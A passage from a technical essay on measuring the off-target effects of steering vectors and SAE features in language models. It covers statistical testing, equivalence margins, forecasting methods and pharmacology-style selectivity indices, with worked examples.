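Suppose the five strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that the answers to one prompt have average expertise scores of 2.9, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2. The best-fitting line falls by 0.17 per unit of strength, or 0.68 points over the whole range. The average of this change over the 96 prompts is one cell of the matrix. To test whether a cell differs from zero, Ong and colleagues in effect computed

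*t* = average change / (*s* / √96),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the change across prompts. The sample size here is 96, although each prompt has 20 answers. Extra answers make the slope for a prompt more precise, but they can't show how the vector acts on other prompts.

A straight-line fit can miss an effect. If a behaviour declines when the vector is applied in either direction, as accuracy often does, the two declines cancel and the slope is near zero. Ong and colleagues tested for curvature and found little, but they tested only cells where the slope was already significant. Anyone using slopes should also compare the scores at both ends of the range with the score at zero.

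### What steering changed

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target cells tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The average vector changed between a third and a half of the panel, mostly by small amounts. The largest side effects on Gemma-3-4B were about one point. Steering towards minimal answers, the listed behaviour closest to concision, lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 and the score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) by 0.90. The vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed nine. Effect sizes aren't comparable between models because each model tolerated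 a different range of steering strengths.

Many of these side effects belong to one pattern. About 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix lies along a single axis from elaboration to terseness. Vectors at one end increase initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation together, and vectors at the other end reduce all of them. To estimate how many separate patterns there are, Ong and colleagues split the matrix into independent patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on (its singular values), and computed the participation ratio,

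PR = (Σ σₖ²)² / Σ σₖ⁴.

If four patterns are equally strong, the ratio is 4. If one accounts for 64 per cent of the variance and three others for 12 per cent each, it is 2.2. Ong and colleagues put all behaviours on the same scale, so that the ones that varied most didn't dominate, and obtained ratios of 4.6, 4.8 and 4.9. Shuffled matrices gave 23 to 26.

Steering produced about five kinds of variation, though the panel can measure about 30. Ong and colleagues got 29 to 32 when they applied the same calculation to scores of unsteered text, so redundancy in the list of behaviours doesn't explain the low number. Answer length accounts for at most 19 per cent of the measured effects, so the main axis isn't just answer length.

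This complicates any count of side effects, because a concision vector with 25 hits may be changing one broad trait that those 25 behaviours share. But when Ong and colleagues subtracted the main axis, most of the effect remained for 43 to 50 per cent of the significant side effects. A profile is easier to interpret if it lists the hits and gives the number that remain after this subtraction.

Some behaviours also change no matter which vector is used for steering. The choice of behaviour explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in effect size, while the choice of vector explained only 5 to 15 per cent. A hit on a very changeable behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the particular vector, just as a hit on the muscarinic M1 receptor, which a third of all compounds hit, is weak evidence about a particular compound. Comparing each change with the changes that other vectors cause in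 the same behaviour would show how large it is for that behaviour.

A tester can't save work by measuring a pair of behaviours in one direction and assuming the effect in the other direction has the same sign. Among pairs that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs, meaning that steering the first behaviour raised the second but steering the second lowered the first. There were 39, 95 and 53 of these opposite-sign pairs. A stricter test of each pair as a whole confirmed all 39, 89 of the 90 that had enough data among the 95, and 46 of the 53.

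### How far to trust the scores

Ong and colleagues checked that the procedure doesn't create side effects by itself. A random direction changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered just six cells of the matrix, so it can rule out a gross fault in the scoring but not one limited to certain behaviours.

They also built each matrix twice, using a separate half of the prompts each time. The rank correlations between the two versions were 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86. Differences between the six prompt sets were much less reproducible. On Gemma-3-4B, after they subtracted each pair's average effect, the remainder for a single prompt set correlated at only 0.28 between halves. The matrix is therefore good evidence of a vector's average effect over these prompts, but poor evidence of its effect on a particular kind of answer, such as coding.

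The judge model is the weakest part of the method. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of a second judge from another developer, Qwen-3.6-27B, which rescored some of the answers. Agreement with a person was much lower. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. Ong and colleagues had set a rank correlation of 0.70 as the pass mark, and four behaviours passed: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30.

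One rater and 20 answers are too few to show that the judge was wrong about the other 11. The rater also started from drafts written by a language model, which if anything should have raised the agreement. But the check does show that two judge models can agree closely on a score that a person would not give. It is worth having several people rate a sample of the answers behind a particular cell, such as the effect of a concision vector on apparent expertise, before relying on it.

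### False hits and missed effects

A result with *p* below 0.05 is one that would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the component had no effect. On a panel of 67 behaviours, each vector has 66 off-target tests. A vector with no side effects at all would therefore produce about

66 × 0.05 = 3.3

false hits. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 97 per cent. Over the 3,432 cells of a whole matrix, the expected number is 172.

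The bluntest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 66 tests that gives 0.00076, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5 per cent but misses many real effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

*p*ₖ ≤ (*k* / *m*) × 0.05,

where *k* is its rank and *m* the number of tests, and counts everything up to that rank as a hit. Take ten behaviours, six of them with *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.040, and the rest well above 0.05. Without correction there are six hits. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first six ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so four count. Bonferroni leaves two. The procedure aims to keep false hits to 5 per cent of all hits on average, which for the 1,124 side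 effects on Gemma-3-4B would be at most about 56.

The correction's significance threshold depends on the other results in the batch. The effective threshold is about 0.016 when a third of the cells are significant, as on Gemma-3-4B, and 0.025 when half are, as on Qwen2.5-7B. The same vector will therefore get slightly more hits when tested alongside vectors with many side effects than when tested alongside narrow ones. To compare components fairly, a tester should correct all their results in one batch.

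Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the risk of reporting a side effect that doesn't exist. But someone who claims that a component is selective is more likely to miss a real side effect, and a strict correction increases that risk because it removes hits, which makes the component look narrower. For the harms on a panel, missing a real effect is usually worse than reporting a false one.

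The size of effect that can go undetected depends on the noise and the number of prompts. The detection limits of Ong and colleagues were typically 0.10 to 0.12 points. For example, if the change in a behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across prompts, the standard error with 96 prompts is 0.041. A significance threshold of 0.016 then requires a measured change of about 2.4 standard errors, or 0.10 points. A true change of exactly 0.10 points would miss the threshold half of the time. Ong and colleagues record every cell that misses the threshold as zero, so a zero means only that any effect is probably small.

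Using 24 prompts instead of 96 would double the limit to 0.20, the median size of the side effects on Gemma-3-4B. A tester would then miss roughly half of these side effects, and the vectors would look about twice as selective.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

Showing that a component does not affect a behaviour requires a test that can support the absence of an effect. Pharmacologists developed one to check whether two formulations of the same drug, such as a branded tablet and a generic copy, deliver the same amount of it to the bloodstream. Previously, they had usually tested for a difference and, if they found none, checked that the study was large enough to have detected one. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) evaluates that method against one that assumes the formulations differ unless the data show they are similar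 enough. The second method has since become the standard.

The tester first sets a margin *m*, the smallest change that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses: that the true change is −*m* or lower, and that it is +*m* or higher. If the tester can reject both at the 0.05 level, they conclude that the change is within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie entirely between −*m* and +*m*. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives the procedure in this second form and uses it to compare two ways of reading information from a model's activations.

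The table applies a margin of 0.10 points to four invented results for a concision vector. The first three use 96 prompts and the last uses 384. All four use the standard deviation of 0.4 from above.

| Behaviour | Measured change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +0.02 | −0.05 to +0.09 | No meaningful effect |
| Formality | +0.06 | −0.01 to +0.13 | Undecided |
| Apparent expertise | −0.25 | −0.32 to −0.18 | Meaningful effect |
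| Use of humour | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | Real but negligible |

In an ordinary significance test, politeness and formality would both show "no significant effect", even though the results rule out a meaningful change only in politeness. Humour would also count as a side effect.

The tester should justify the margin and set it before seeing the results, since any two results count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and small compared with the usual disagreement between annotators. Few researchers take these steps. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none came with a margin stated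 in advance.

Narrow margins are expensive. If the true change is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing is about

*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × *s* / *m*)².

With *s* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.10, this gives 137 prompts, and halving the margin quadruples the number to about 550. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give 99 prompts. With 99 prompts, each of the two tests has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, but both succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. If the true change isn't zero, the tester needs more prompts.

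Each test needs even more prompts if a vector must pass tests on several behaviours. A harmless vector with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent harm tests has only an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten. Raising that 11 per cent to 80 per cent takes about 250 prompts per test.

An average change can pass an equivalence test even when many individual answers change. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, although 9.1 per cent of answers had gone from right to wrong and 8.5 per cent from wrong to right. A steering vector that made half of the answers ruder and the other half politer could likewise pass an equivalence test for politeness. The spread of changes across prompts would reveal this, so it belongs in the report next to the average.

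### Predicting the effects of a steering vector

Measuring a matrix takes many generations, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. The usual one is the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the vectors for concision and rudeness have a high cosine similarity, one might expect steering towards concision to make the model ruder.

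Ong and colleagues tested this by hiding one behaviour at a time and predicting its effects from the cosines. The plain cosine explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in the three models. They also tried several refined versions and, after seeing the results, picked the best one for each model, which explained 22, 23 and 19 per cent. Part of the failure is unavoidable because the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A. In many pairs, A's effect on B and B's effect on A have opposite signs, so the cosine can't predict both correctly.

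Some developers use the same idea as a safety check, assuming that a vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction won't affect refusal. Across about 50 vectors per model, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 did not show that the true correlation is negligible. But the upper limits of the 95 per cent intervals were only 0.06 to 0.19, and a useful check would need a higher positive correlation than that.

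Ong and colleagues then built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered text. They trained a linear probe for each behaviour, a direction *r* in a later layer along which activations track the judge's score. They also fitted a matrix *W* that predicts activations in that later layer from those in the layer where steering takes place. The predicted effect of a vector *v* on a behaviour is the dot product

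effect = (*Wv*) · *r*.

In a toy model with two activations, let the steering vector be *v* = (1, 0) and the probe for expertise be *r* = (0.2, 0.9). Their dot product is 0.2, which predicts a rise in expertise. If the intervening layers turn *v* into *Wv* = (0.8, −0.5), the dot product with *r* becomes 0.16 − 0.45 = −0.29, which predicts a fall. The forecast uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, so swapping the two behaviours can change the result.

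The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured profiles of a new vector, for the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | What it needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Propagation forecast | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the profile of the most similar vector | A measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
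| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast orders a whole profile clearly better than the cosine does. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it had the right sign in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of cases, against 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. But the plain cosine had the right sign in 66, 75 and 67 per cent on its own top tenth, and Ong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. The reasons to prefer the forecast are therefore its better ordering and its ability to cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

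It is also poor at finding the largest side effects. That top tenth of predictions contained only about a fifth of the effects that were actually in the top tenth. Listing the behaviours that other vectors change most, with no information about the new vector, found more of them because effect size depends mainly on the behaviour measured. A laboratory that already has a matrix for a model can therefore make its best guess about a new vector from that matrix.

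Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and fed the actual change in activations to the same probes, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, close to the forecast's. A direction that detects expertise in ordinary text is evidently a mediocre predictor of how expert the steered text will sound, as expected given the gap between detecting a concept and changing it.

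### Predicting the effects of an SAE feature

Duan tried to predict which SAE features would be well-behaved. The experiment covered 300 features from one SAE for each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of various texts and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|, where Δᵢ is the change in the model's next-token scores on text *i* and Δ̄ is the average change over all texts. It is 1 if steering always pushes the scores along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of SAE features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

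The predictors, which needed no steering, included how close the feature's direction lies to its neighbours, how often it is active alongside other features, and which tokens its direction promotes. Without activation strength, the combined predictors had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.63 with the raw number of features moved. Their rank correlation with stability was 0.55 and 0.59 in the two smallest models, 0.36 in Llama and 0.03 in Gemma.

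Duan then ranked features that the predictor had not seen, took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking and steered with them on new texts.

| Setting | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
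| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The ranking helped with both selectivity and collateral spread only in GPT-2, and the result for collateral spread there is fragile. Its *p*-value was 0.020 before correction. Correcting for the eight main comparisons raises it to 0.032 with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and to 0.079 with a stricter method. Correcting for all 18 comparisons that Duan reports raises it to 0.059 with Benjamini–Hochberg. The advantage also disappeared when Duan doubled the steering strength. The most convincing result for selectivity is in Llama, where a reduction of about a quarter remains significant after every correction. But with a larger SAE for the same model, the difference shrank to 0.25 against 0.29 and was no longer significant.

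The best single predictor of how many features moved also differed between settings. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which is how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours. In Pythia and Llama it was the size of a feature's direct effect on the next-token scores. A tester with a new model therefore has to measure some features before knowing which predictor to use.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly one has to push a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma 2 and Llama, features in more crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength. The rank correlations between crowding and required strength were −0.29 to −0.55 in the Gemma 2 settings with usable data, and −0.16 to −0.27 in Llama. Crowding helped rank the features but didn't predict how much strength each one needed, since a regression on the same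 measures explained almost none of the variance in required strength. In Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict even the ranking among features that responded.

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded feature also steers its neighbours, which helps when the neighbours promote refusal too. In the Gemma model with the strongest correlation, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of other features. When the neighbours represent something else, steering should affect other behaviours as well. Consistent with this, Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 moved more features downstream. Choosing the features that are easiest to steer could therefore mean choosing unselective ones. Nobody has tested this directly, as Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects. Crowded features also need less steering strength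 for the same result, which might offset some of the off-target effects.

Simple properties of steering vectors haven't proved more informative. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, tested vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between how well a vector worked and how far apart the examples with and without the behaviour were was −0.045, although Bas and Novak had expected vectors to work better when the examples were further apart. With 50 behaviours, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a weak relationship remains possible.

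The kind of behaviour better predicted how well steering worked. Steering towards personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 for telling the model to adopt them. Steering towards public figures such as Marie Curie scored 51.4, against 89.1 for instructions. Bas and Novak steered only one layer of one model. They measured the intended trait, coherence and relevance, but did not test a panel of other behaviours.

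### When a forecast is worth using

These methods are useful for deciding what to test. A full panel takes less compute per vector than you might expect from the total of 128,000 generations. According to figures from Ong and colleagues, generating and scoring the text took roughly 200 GPU-hours per model, or about three per vector. For a single vector that someone plans to deploy, a forecast saves too little compute to justify the risk of an error. But testing all 16,384 features of a small SAE this way would take nearly 50,000 GPU-hours, so a quick ranking is valuable even if it is rough.

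Steering vectors can be ranked this way by the length of *Wv*. This length had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with a vector's total side effects per unit of strength. Adjusting for the different strengths that Ong and colleagues used lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56. A vector may have few side effects because it does very little, so it makes sense to discard candidates with a weak on-target effect before ranking the rest.

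None of these forecasts can replace the panel as evidence of selectivity. They rank effects without giving their size in points, so they can't show that a change is smaller than a margin. They also cover only the behaviours someone has listed and trained a probe for, or proxies such as downstream features, so like the panel, they miss effects on anything else. Even among the effects it ranked as largest, the propagation forecast got a fifth to a third of the signs wrong, which matters because the sign determines whether a component is acceptable when the behaviour is a harm such as complying with dangerous requests.

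A tester who uses a forecast to rank candidates should run the panel on a few chosen at random from the whole pool, as well as on the top-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates are no more selective than the random ones, the ranking doesn't work for that model, and the tester can stop using it before it excludes any good candidates.

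## Reducing a profile to a number

A finished panel gives each component a profile, with one measured change for every behaviour. Comparing fifty profiles of 67 numbers by eye is impractical, so most testers will want to reduce each one to a single score. Drug researchers have proposed many indices for this, though Disney (2020) notes that the field has no standard method. The indices can rank the same drugs in very different orders because each measures a different aspect of selectivity.

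In the formulas below, *e*ᵢ is the absolute value of a component's effect on behaviour *i* at one steering strength. The drug versions mostly use the association constant, Ka = 1/Kd, which is larger when binding is tighter. Replacing Ka with *e*ᵢ is only an analogy.

### Counting the hits

The selectivity score goes back to Karaman and colleagues, who mapped 38 inhibitors across 317 kinases in *A quantitative analysis of kinase inhibitor selectivity* (2008). It is the share of the panel that a drug hits:

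*S*(*x*) = number of targets hit beyond a threshold *x* / number of targets tested.

A low score means high selectivity. The score is easy to understand, but it counts all binding stronger than the threshold equally. A drug with a Kd of 1 nM for one kinase and 1,000 nM for another gets the same *S*(3 μM) as a drug with a Kd of 1 nM for both. *Progress towards a public chemogenomic set for protein kinases*, which counts a hit at 90 per cent inhibition, acknowledges that the choice of threshold is arbitrary and affects how selective a compound looks. It also warns against comparing scores from panels of different sizes.

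A drug can also get a perfect score by binding weakly. Bosc, Meyer and Bonnet (2017), in *The use of novel selectivity metrics in kinase research*, compared twelve versions of six indices on 72 inhibitors. The inhibitor CI-1040 had a Kd of about 126 nM for the kinase it bound most tightly. At a threshold of 100 nM, it hit no kinases and scored 0, so they left it out of the ranking.

### Measuring how the effects are spread

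Three indices avoid a threshold by looking at how the total effect divides among the targets.

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and Graczyk applied it to drugs in *Gini Coefficient* (2007). To calculate it for a component, sort the behaviours from the least to the most affected and plot the cumulative share of the total effect against the cumulative share of behaviours. The coefficient is the area between this curve and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal. With *n* behaviours in ascending order, that equals

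Gini = 2 Σ *i* *e*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *e*ᵢ) − (*n* + 1)/*n*.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all effects are equal and close to 1 when one behaviour accounts for the whole effect. Among the 40 inhibitors that Graczyk examined on 85 kinases, staurosporine scored 0.150 and PD184352 scored 0.905. The original version uses percentage inhibition at a single concentration, so the score depends on the concentration chosen. It also depends on the size of the panel, because adding behaviours that don't respond makes the effects more unequal and raises the score.

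The partition index is the target's share of the total:

*P* = *e*_target / Σ *e*ᵢ.

A value near 1 means high selectivity. One sentence in Bosc and colleagues mistakenly states the reverse, but Mills and colleagues use the index in the correct direction. The index doesn't depend on how the remainder is divided, so 0.5 could mean one strong off-target or a hundred weak ones. An error in the target's value distorts the index more than an error in any other value.

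Uitdehaag and Zaman proposed the selectivity entropy to describe the whole distribution. With *p*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / Σ *e*ᵢ,

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if only one behaviour changes and ln *n* if all *n* change equally, like Tang and colleagues' entropy for languages. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally affected behaviours, which is easier to interpret. A drug that binds two kinases equally has an entropy of 0.69, equivalent to two targets. If the second kinase binds a thousand times more weakly, the entropy is 0.0079, equivalent to 1.01 targets.

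Anyone who writes code to compute the entropy can test it on a drug with a Kd of 1 nM for three kinases and 1,000 nM for two more. The correct value is 1.10, the same as for a drug that binds three targets equally. Uitdehaag and Zaman give 3.07 for this example, which is impossible because the entropy for five targets can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61.

Adding unaffected targets to the panel does not change the entropy, so nobody can improve a score this way. But a drug with two hits among ten kinases also scores the same as one with two hits among a hundred, even though the second result is much better evidence of selectivity.

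### Measuring the distance to a reference point

Bosc and colleagues proposed two simpler indices based on the gap between a drug's strongest target and its others. They express affinity as pKd, the negative logarithm of Kd, so a difference of 1 means a tenfold difference in binding. The window score is

*WS*(*w*) = number of targets within *w* of the strongest / number of targets tested,

and the ranking score is

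*RS*(*x*) = strongest affinity − affinity at rank *x*.

A low window score or a high ranking score indicates selectivity. The window score always counts the strongest target, so it can't fall to zero for a weak drug, but a weak drug can still get the best possible score. With a window of half a unit, 15 of the 72 inhibitors tied for the best score. One of them bound its strongest target with a pKd of 10.4 and another with a pKd of 7, which is about 2,500 times weaker. Bosc and colleagues recommend using at least two window widths.

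CATDS, short for concentration- and target-dependent selectivity, takes the dose into account. Reinecke, Brear and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical proteomics reveals the target landscape of 1,000 kinase inhibitors*, calculated it for compounds they had mixed with proteins from five cancer cell lines. It is

CATDS = occupancy of the target / sum of the occupancies of all targets,

at the concentration where the drug occupies half of the target. The counterpart for a steering vector uses the effects at the target behaviour's EC50. For the concision vector with EC50s of 2 and 8, CATDS at strength 2 is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.059), or 0.89.

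CATDS can distinguish between drugs that have the same partition index. Suppose one drug binds one kinase at 1 nM and ten others at 10 nM, while another binds two kinases at 1 nM. Both have a partition index of 0.5, but their CATDS values are 0.35 and 0.50. The first drug scores lower because, at 1 nM, it occupies 9 per cent of each of the ten more weakly bound kinases. For this drug, the same ratio falls as the dose rises, reaching 0.16 at 9 nM, where 90 per cent of the target is occupied.

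Reinecke and colleagues calculate CATDS either for the protein a compound binds most tightly or for a chosen target. They found about 330 research compounds with a Kd below 1 micromolar and a CATDS above 0.5 for the tightest-binding protein, together covering 72 kinases. But the protein a compound binds most tightly may not be its labelled target. Entospletinib, a clinical inhibitor of the kinase SYK, has fewer targets than two of its rivals but binds another protein more tightly than SYK.

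Wang, Pulkkinen and Aittokallio (2022), in *Target-specific compound selectivity for multi-target drug discovery and repurposing*, make the chosen target the starting point. For a drug whose pKd for that target is *K*, they calculate

global relative potency = *K* − mean pKd for all other targets,

local relative potency = *K* − mean pKd for the five targets with the closest values.

The selectivity score is a weighted average of the two quantities, with equal weights by default. To judge whether a value could have arisen by chance, the score was recalculated after each of 10,000 shuffles of the whole table of drugs and kinases.

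They also searched for the best drugs for each target, meaning those that no other drug beats on both absolute and relative potency. For the kinase PLK1, one such drug is GSK-461364A, which binds PLK1 about 245 times as tightly as its next target. For BI-2536 the ratio is only about four, and it is also less potent than GSK-461364A, so the search rejects it even though its partition index is about 0.74. BI-2536 might have passed if GSK-461364A had not been in the collection. Such a search can help someone choose among available steering vectors, but whether a vector makes the list depends partly on which others are in the collection. The method also needs a nearly complete table, and Wang and colleagues recommend measuring at least 80 per cent of the drug–target pairs.

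### Two components and ten scores

Uitdehaag and Zaman used two hypothetical drugs to show where the partition index fails, and the same example can be applied to network components. Suppose a panel has 11 behaviours. Component A changes its named behaviour by 1.0 point and each of the ten others by 0.1. Component B changes its named behaviour and one other by 1.0 point each, and leaves the other nine unchanged. A lower *S*, entropy or window score means higher selectivity, while on the remaining measures a higher value does.

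| Index | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, threshold 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.18 | How much of the panel changes at all noticeably? |
| *S*, threshold 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | How much of the panel changes substantially? |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.82 | How unequal are the effects? |
| Partition index | 0.50 | 0.50 | What share of the total effect is on target? |
| Entropy | 1.84 | 0.69 | Over how many behaviours does the total effect spread? |
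| Window score, 0.5 points | 0.09 | 0.18 | How many effects come close to the largest? |
| Ranking score, rank 2 | 0.9 | 0 | How far behind is the second-largest effect? |
| Ranking score, rank 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | How far behind is the third-largest effect? |
| Target-specific score | 0.90 | 0.85 | How far does the target stand above the others? |
| Margin over the strongest off-target effect | 10 | 1 | How many times larger is the target effect than the worst side effect? |

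The table omits CATDS, which needs effects measured at the target's EC50. If these effects were measured there, CATDS would equal the partition index.

Components A and B both have a total effect of 2.0. For A, the target's share is 0.5 and each of the ten other shares is 0.05, so the entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 10 × 0.05 × ln 20 = 1.84, equivalent to 6.3 behaviours. B has two shares of 0.5, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69.

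Changing the threshold for *S*, or the rank for the ranking score, can change which component looks better. Adding 22 behaviours that neither component affects would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.41 to 0.80 for A and from 0.82 to 0.94 for B.

The better component depends on the use. Someone deploying a concision vector can probably tolerate ten changes of 0.1 on a four-point scale, but not a second change as large as the intended one, so they would choose A. Someone studying whether a component represents one concept might find B more interesting, because it affects only two behaviours, which could be the same trait under two names. For deployment, the margin is the most informative single number in the table, whereas entropy and the Gini coefficient wrongly rank B above A.

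### The same drugs in different orders

Real drugs show similar disagreements. Uitdehaag and Zaman scored the 38 inhibitors from the 2008 data with six indices. The table shows four of the indices for eight of the drugs.

| Drug | *S*(3 μM) | Gini | Partition index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-103 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| GW-2580 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| SB-431542 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 1.56 |
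| MLN-518 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.58 |
| Sunitinib | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 2.05 |
| ZD-6474 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 2.88 |
| Staurosporine | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 2.91 |
| Dasatinib | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 3.21 |

MLN-518 and ZD-6474 have nearly the same partition index. But MLN-518 binds only ten kinases with a Kd below 3 micromolar, four of them about equally tightly, while ZD-6474 binds 79. The entropy distinguishes them, ranking MLN-518 15th and ZD-6474 33rd.

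SB-431542 ranks 31st by partition index and 14th by entropy, but the values behind those ranks can't both come from the same shares. If a drug's largest share is *p*, its entropy must be at least −ln *p*. A partition index of 0.14 therefore requires an entropy of at least 1.97, but the table gives 1.56. The values for sunitinib, staurosporine and dasatinib are inconsistent in the same way. Uitdehaag and Zaman took the partition values from earlier work, which may have used each drug's intended target instead of its strongest one. Some of the apparent disagreement between the indices may therefore come from mixing two definitions.

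The entropy can also give odd results. Staurosporine binds about three times as many kinases as dasatinib but has a lower entropy. It binds two kinases extremely tightly, with Kds of 0.024 and 0.037 nM, and these make up so much of the total that the many others have little effect on the entropy.

The Gini coefficient gives the strangest order, with GW-2580 appearing much less selective than dasatinib. Bosc and colleagues found the same problem in a larger data set, where the Gini coefficient had almost no correlation with the other indices. Both they and Uitdehaag and Zaman suspect that the problem comes from converting Kd values into percentages of inhibition. This could happen because Bosc and colleagues assigned a Kd of 10.1 micromolar to every pair with no confirmed binding, which converts to 9 per cent inhibition at a concentration of 1 micromolar. A drug that binds one of 439 kinases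 at 1 nanomolar would then seem to inhibit the other 438 by 9 per cent each, and its Gini coefficient would be only 0.02. A drug that binds half of the kinases at 1 nanomolar would get 0.42. This may also explain the parabola that Bosc and colleagues found when they plotted the Gini coefficient against *S*.

The other indices agreed better in that data set, except when their settings differed widely. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the partition index and 0.90 with a window score two units wide. The two-unit window score had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with a half-unit window score. The half-unit score ranked staurosporine, the textbook example of an unselective inhibitor, third out of 72.

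It is less clear which indices give similar results when another laboratory repeats the measurements. Uitdehaag and Zaman had a second company test 16 of the drugs and concluded that entropy was among the most robust indices. Bosc and colleagues compared 19 drugs across two data sets and found correlations of 0.13 for entropy and 0.25 for the partition index, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for *S*.

This is probably because their second data set contained only percentages of inhibition at 0.5 micromolar, which they had to convert into IC50 values (the concentrations that give half inhibition). An inhibition of 99 per cent converts to an IC50 of 5 nM, and 99.9 per cent converts to 0.5 nM, so an error of less than one percentage point can greatly change a kinase's share of the total. *S* doesn't change, because both values count as hits. For the same reason, it is best to avoid calculating shares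 from steering scores near the top or bottom of their scale, where large differences in effect produce small differences in score.

### How noise changes the score

Small random errors can add up across a large panel. Suppose a component changes its named behaviour by 1.0 and truly affects none of the 66 others, but each of the others has a spurious reading of 0.01. The spurious readings add up to 0.66, so the target's share falls to 1/1.66, or 0.60. The entropy is

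0.60 × ln 1.66 + 66 × 0.006 × ln 166 = 2.34.

That is equivalent to about ten equally affected behaviours, although the component affects only one. The Gini coefficient is also affected, falling from 0.99 to 0.59. *S* with a threshold of 0.2 does not change.

Real noise can be worse. With 96 prompts and the standard deviation of 0.4 points used in earlier examples, the standard error of each change is 0.041. The typical spurious reading is then 0.033 in absolute value, and the entropy of a perfectly selective component rises to about 3.3, equivalent to some 27 behaviours. Its margin would also look finite, at roughly 10, because the largest of 66 spurious readings would typically be about 0.105. Component A, whose true margin is 10, would be hard to tell from a component with no side effects.

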